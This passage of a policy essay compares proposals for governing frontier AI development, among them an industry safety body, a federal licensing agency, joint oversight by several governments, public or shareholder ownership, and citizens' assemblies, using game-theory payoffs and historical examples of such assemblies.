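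The companies have modeled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and SAFA would have no such overseer. Voters could not remove SAFA's leaders, though the people considered for those roles include some with experience in government, such as former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar.

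| Test | The accord | Super Intelligence Force | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents those affected | Only through the president who signed it | The president picks the members, who consult other groups but can ignore them | Three companies are designing it |
| Open to view | The text is public, but the audits go to company boards | It issues statements about private meetings | Not yet clear |
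| Answerable | Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking it | Congress can question its members, and voters can elect a different president | It would have no public body above it |
| Fast enough | The first deadlines fall three months after signing | Probably, since officials need no vote to act | Not for any model released in 2026 |

The Force does best in this table because its members at least answer to an elected president. But voters can judge it only if they know what it does, and the administration has not been open about its work on AI. In August, the White House would not say whether it would publish its framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

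The next Congress may force more disclosure. According to Novak, in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, Democrats won control of both chambers in November and are likely to start investigations when the new members take their seats in January. Committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's consent, so accountability could improve before any new law passes.

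### Insiders who want a slower pace

Some employees of the companies that set the pace of AI development are asking for public control over it. In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international slowdown. The figure comes from an essay by Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister (Landemore and Tang, 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*).

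Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* also called for global coordination, but only as the last step, after outside evaluators and an agreement among companies in democratic countries. The employees therefore asked for public authority more directly than he did. Amodei came closer to their position in November, when he proposed regulators with the power to halt AI training.

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta trails some of its rivals, so a slowdown might be against its interests. But he has some reason to be wary, because an agreement among leading companies to hold back their products would look a lot like a cartel.

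Companies that ask for rules may also gain from them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Regulation could benefit a leading AI company because large companies can more easily afford to comply. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% at one with $100 million. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might struggle to take part in setting its standards.

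Lawmakers can deal with the cost of compliance by exempting small companies, as California did. Designing a slowdown is harder. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another. A limit on how fast labs may improve would preserve that lead for as long as the rule lasted, while a cap on capability would let the second lab catch up as the leader waited. Both rules would slow the frontier, but the leader would much prefer the first because it would stay ahead.

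A company's motive doesn't make its proposal wrong, and the public may want a slowdown even if it helps Anthropic. But the choice between those two rules is worth billions of dollars to the companies, so someone with no stake in the outcome should make it. The employees' letter is a little harder to dismiss as self-interest, since many signatories presumably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

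### A licensing agency

The aviation-style rules Amodei proposed in June would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified third party would test the model for the four kinds of risk he named, and the government could then block or reverse its release. A public agency could run the tests itself or license and inspect private testers, an approach Amodei calls "regulatory markets".

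This would bind developers more firmly than anything the companies have offered, because a company that disagreed would have to persuade the agency, a court or Congress. It would also be reasonably open, since American agencies normally have to publish proposed rules, accept comments from anybody and explain their final decisions. Congress can change the agency's powers, cut its budget or question its head in public. But the agency would answer only to Americans, so people in other countries would have no more say than they have now.

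Aviation also shows the risk of private testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress investigated and tightened the law in 2020, but this accountability came only after the deaths. An AI agency that relied on private testers would face the same risk, particularly if developers could choose a tester known to be lenient.

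On the other hand, the FAA grounded the entire American fleet three days after the second crash. A regulator with standing authority can act within days, even though the law that created it took years. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the agency would have to act on open weights before release. A rule about releases would also miss a model that a developer uses only internally to speed up its own research. Amodei's November proposal would close most of that gap because it also covers training.

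Congress already has proposals to start from. Khan (2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, and that two representatives had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. But in September, Duball reports, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by a House task force.

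A Democratic Congress couldn't create the licensing agency before 2029 without Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By Novak's early count, Democrats had won at least 54 seats in the Senate and 252 in the House. Winning every undecided race, two in the Senate and 25 in the House, would bring them to 56 and 277.

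### Several governments together

In the September CBS interview quoted by Obsolete, Amodei was open to joint oversight by several democratic governments, but he didn't say which ones, what they would decide, or how they would settle disagreements.

The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments review each model independently, and each has a 70% chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one.

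| What it takes to block a model | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government objects | 99.8% | 41% |
| At least three of the five object | 84% | 0.9% |
| All five object | 17% | 0.001% |

If every government has to agree before a model can be stopped, they will stop almost none, which would suit the developers. If any one government can stop a model, the public is very safe but loses many good products, and a government could block a foreign company's model as leverage in an unrelated dispute. In this example, majority voting does well on both safety and access to good products, but real governments share information and allies, so they would make the same mistakes as each other more often.

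Having several regulators helped in the 737 MAX case. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did, and European regulators grounded it the day after China. The FAA, the regulator closest to Boeing, was one of the last to act. If an American agency became too friendly with American AI labs, other governments with real powers could act when it did not.

The European Union comes closest to joint oversight today, because 27 elected governments enforce the same law on any company that sells general-purpose AI there. More than five years passed between the first proposal for that law, in April 2021, and enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models, in August 2026. Joint oversight would represent far more people than an American agency would, although not those who live under autocracies. But it is unlikely to arrive in time for the models that worry Amodei most.

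Obsolete argues that the offer itself is presumptuous, because if an entrepreneur had been the first to build nuclear weapons, nobody would have been satisfied to hear that he was open to governments having a say in their use. It seems right that governments should be the ones deciding. But as long as Anthropic operates under American law, Congress doesn't need Amodei's permission to share authority with American allies.

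### Public goals and public ownership

A regulator can stop a company from doing something dangerous but can't easily make it do something useful. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, an agenda for economic democracy, proposes that, in addition to regulating AI, the public set its goals, share its profits and own part of the companies.

One Project wants citizens to deliberate on what AI should be for, and governments to buy AI that serves those purposes, such as tutors that help children learn instead of keeping them on a screen. These contracts would bind only companies that want the government's business. Governments could also require companies that train on humanity's collective writing to spend a share of their resources on public priorities. Cities already let residents make similar choices on a smaller scale. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, residents decided how to spend as much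 as $160 million of public money in a single year.

Procurement could start sooner than the rest of this agenda, because governments already buy AI and can ask the public what to buy without needing a treaty. This would give the public some say over what companies build, but very little over how fast they build it or what they keep in-house.

Public ownership would give the public a say over those decisions. One Project wants the public to hold a governing stake in every AI company above a certain size, through institutions that don't answer to whichever party won the last election. A 51% stake in Anthropic alone would cost about $490 billion at its June valuation of $965 billion. One Project thinks the most likely opportunity is a crisis in which governments take shares in return for a bailout. But by the time a company needs a bailout, it has probably already made its most important decisions.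 A golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions, would be much cheaper and could come sooner.

If the public's representatives don't depend on an election, a president can't use their shares to reward friends, but voters can't remove them for doing a bad job either. Like Anthropic's trustees, they could end up unaccountable to the public. Choosing them by lot and replacing them often might help.

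One Project's own example shows how hard it is to make public control last. In the 1920s Congress declared the airwaves public property and gave broadcasters duties to the public. One Project says lobbyists then weakened those duties over several decades until they meant little. The group concludes that rules need to be backed by public ownership. But lobbyists could also influence public owners, and they would have good reason to try if those owners controlled a trillion-dollar company.

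### Shares in place of votes

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) favors giving the public a say through the stock market. One or more companies would build AGI under government regulation, and people, pension funds and governments all over the world could buy their shares. Shareholders would get a portion of the profits and votes on how the company is run. Foreign governments, even rival ones, could invest up to a limit, such as 20% for any one country.

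Bostrom expects shared ownership of the leading AGI project to work partly because property law is old and familiar, while a new body designed for AGI might fail under pressure. Powerful people who owned shares would also have a reason to protect the arrangement, and a country that owned part of the project would have less reason to race against it. The host government could still block unsafe products or halt development. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it, so elected politicians would give up some of the power they have today.

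He concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. If the United States nationalized AGI, about 96% of humanity would own none of it. He compares nationalization with stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned AGI equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership, which is slightly more equal.

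That comparison suits profits better than power. A shareholder with 0.1% of the shares gets 0.1% of the dividends but may never affect a vote. A better measure of power is the size of the smallest group that could win every vote. If every American had an equal say in a national project, that group would be just over half of Americans, or about 2.1% of humanity. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably a larger fraction of its shares, so under open investment about 1% of humanity could win every vote. Neither arrangement is close to democratic, but open investment is worse on this measure.

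Giving some shares more votes than others could concentrate power much further. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be spread widely, and charities or governments could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

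A listed company has to publish accounts, and its shareholders can replace its directors, so the corporate model is fairly open and answerable to owners. Bostrom thinks the present system is already roughly like this, so it would also be the quickest model to set up. It lacks representation, though. People who own no shares can be badly harmed by AGI, and shareholders may vote for a risk because it is profitable.

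### Is the race a stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development. It would reflect the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. Their case depends on the claim that the AI race is closer to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, than to the usual comparison, a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he no longer trusts the others to stay.

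Suppose two countries can each either pace AI development or race. Pacing is worth 4 to each country if both do it, and nothing to a country that does it alone. Racing is worth 3 whatever the other does. If a country thinks the other will pace with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from pacing and 3 from racing, so pacing is better only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will pace. At 80% it expects 3.2 from pacing and will pace, but at 60% it expects only 2.4 and will race, although both would be better off pacing together.

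Now suppose that racing while the other side paces is worth 5, because it brings a decisive lead. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. For pacing to be better, 4*p* would have to exceed 3 + 2*p*, which would require a probability above 150%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a country that trusted its rival completely would race, since 5 is more than 4.

| Payoffs | If the other side paces | If the other side races | When pacing is better |
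|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 4 | 0 | |
| Racing in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 | Above 75% confidence |
| Racing when a lead is decisive | 5 | 3 | Never |
| The same, with a penalty of 2 for racing | 3 | 1 | Above 50% confidence |

In a stag hunt, an assembly could help by making each side more confident in the other. Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators who are hired by the labs and apply the labs' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. An assembly that belonged to neither side could define what pacing means, help choose the inspectors and announce what they found. But it couldn't inspect a data center itself or make Beijing or Washington let anyone in.

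Each lab also needs more confidence in every rival when more than two labs are involved. If a lab has six rivals and each is 95% likely to pace, the chance that all six do is about 74%, just short of the 75% it needs. A company that never joined the agreement could also make it fail for everyone.

If a lead is decisive, somebody has to change the payoffs. With a penalty of 2 for racing, pacing becomes worthwhile above 50% confidence. The governments that control the supply of advanced chips could impose such a penalty. An assembly lacks that power, but it might make a penalty easier to justify to people in many countries.

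Landemore and Tang reason that a lead isn't worth having if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is true for a country that believes the danger is serious. A government that thinks the risk is small and the prize is world dominance will see a prisoner's dilemma instead, and companies may see one too, because they keep the gains from racing while others bear most of the losses. The same race can therefore be a stag hunt for the public and a prisoner's dilemma for the firms. This is a better argument for the assembly than the one about trust, because the assembly's members would bear the losses themselves and might choose to pace development where an executive would not. But the assembly would need the power to decide, which it would not have if it served only as a witness.

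One Project has tried to work out how a global assembly could get such power. In its proposed Global AI Assembly, citizens would set goals and limits, and a body of experts would turn them into technical standards. National governments would do most of the enforcing, through control of chips, existing law, lawsuits and public shareholdings. One Project's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspectors. But when they find a violation, the agency reports it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

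A global assembly would represent the people affected by AI better than any other proposal here, which would also make it easy for powerful countries to ignore. If it had 1,000 members drawn in proportion to population, about 42 would be American. It is hard to imagine Congress letting the other 958 decide how fast American companies may develop AI, or the Chinese government letting its citizens speak freely in an assembly that might criticize it.

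### When governments could ignore the assembly

Governments have held many citizens' assemblies but have nearly always kept the right to reject their recommendations. In Ireland, which held the best-known ones, a convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, with an independent chair, recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. In both cases, the assembly gave politicians a way to act on a subject they had found too divisive to settle.

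The Irish government did less to act on recommendations when it had less to gain. The same convention recommended lowering the voting age to 16, and the government promised a referendum but then dropped the idea. A third assembly proposed that the constitution oblige the state to support people who care for relatives. The government put a weaker version to voters in 2024, and they rejected it by nearly three to one.

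In France, President Macron promised in 2019 that the proposals of a 150-member climate convention would go "without a filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. No court could enforce this political promise, although One Project calls the convention's recommendations binding. The members produced 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three. Ministers and parliament weakened many of the others. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. Members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their work.

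British Columbia gave its assembly more power. Before 160 citizens met in 2004 to consider the province's voting system, the government promised to hold a referendum on whatever they recommended. Nearly 58% of voters backed the new system, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. A government can therefore promise a referendum and still limit an assembly's power through the threshold it sets.

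The only global assembly had the least effect. In 2021, 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world deliberated online about climate change and presented a declaration at the UN's climate summit in Glasgow. The negotiators were not required to respond to it.

These cases suggest that an assembly succeeds when it helps a government do something the government finds difficult, and fails when it asks for something powerful interests oppose. A slowdown in AI could fall into either category. A president who privately wanted one might be grateful for the political cover an assembly provided, but AI companies would fight it much harder than airlines fought the French proposals.

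Timing is a problem too. One Project says an assembly can produce policy in weeks, and a well-prepared assembly probably could. But the Irish abortion assembly took about five months to reach its recommendations, and the referendum came 13 months later. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in those 18 months.

Belgium's German-speaking region has a partial answer. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens drawn by lot, rather than politicians, has decided which subjects the next citizens' assembly will take up. Parliament has to debate the assembly's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. Because the council is permanent, nobody has to negotiate a new process for each question.

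Congress could attach a standing panel of citizens, chosen by lot, to a licensing agency. The panel would decide how much of each kind of risk is acceptable, and the agency would have to apply that standard to every model unless it published its reasons for departing from it and Congress agreed. The panel's slow deliberations would take place before a model was ready, so the agency could still rule on a release within days. Companies would find it hard to lobby a panel whose members change every year, and a rule that favored the leading lab would have to withstand questions from people who own no part of that lab.

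Such a panel would still be American, but Germany, India and Kenya could convene their own panels with the same briefing and questions. If all three panels rejected a risk that the American agency had accepted, the agency could still go ahead, but it would have to do so publicly.
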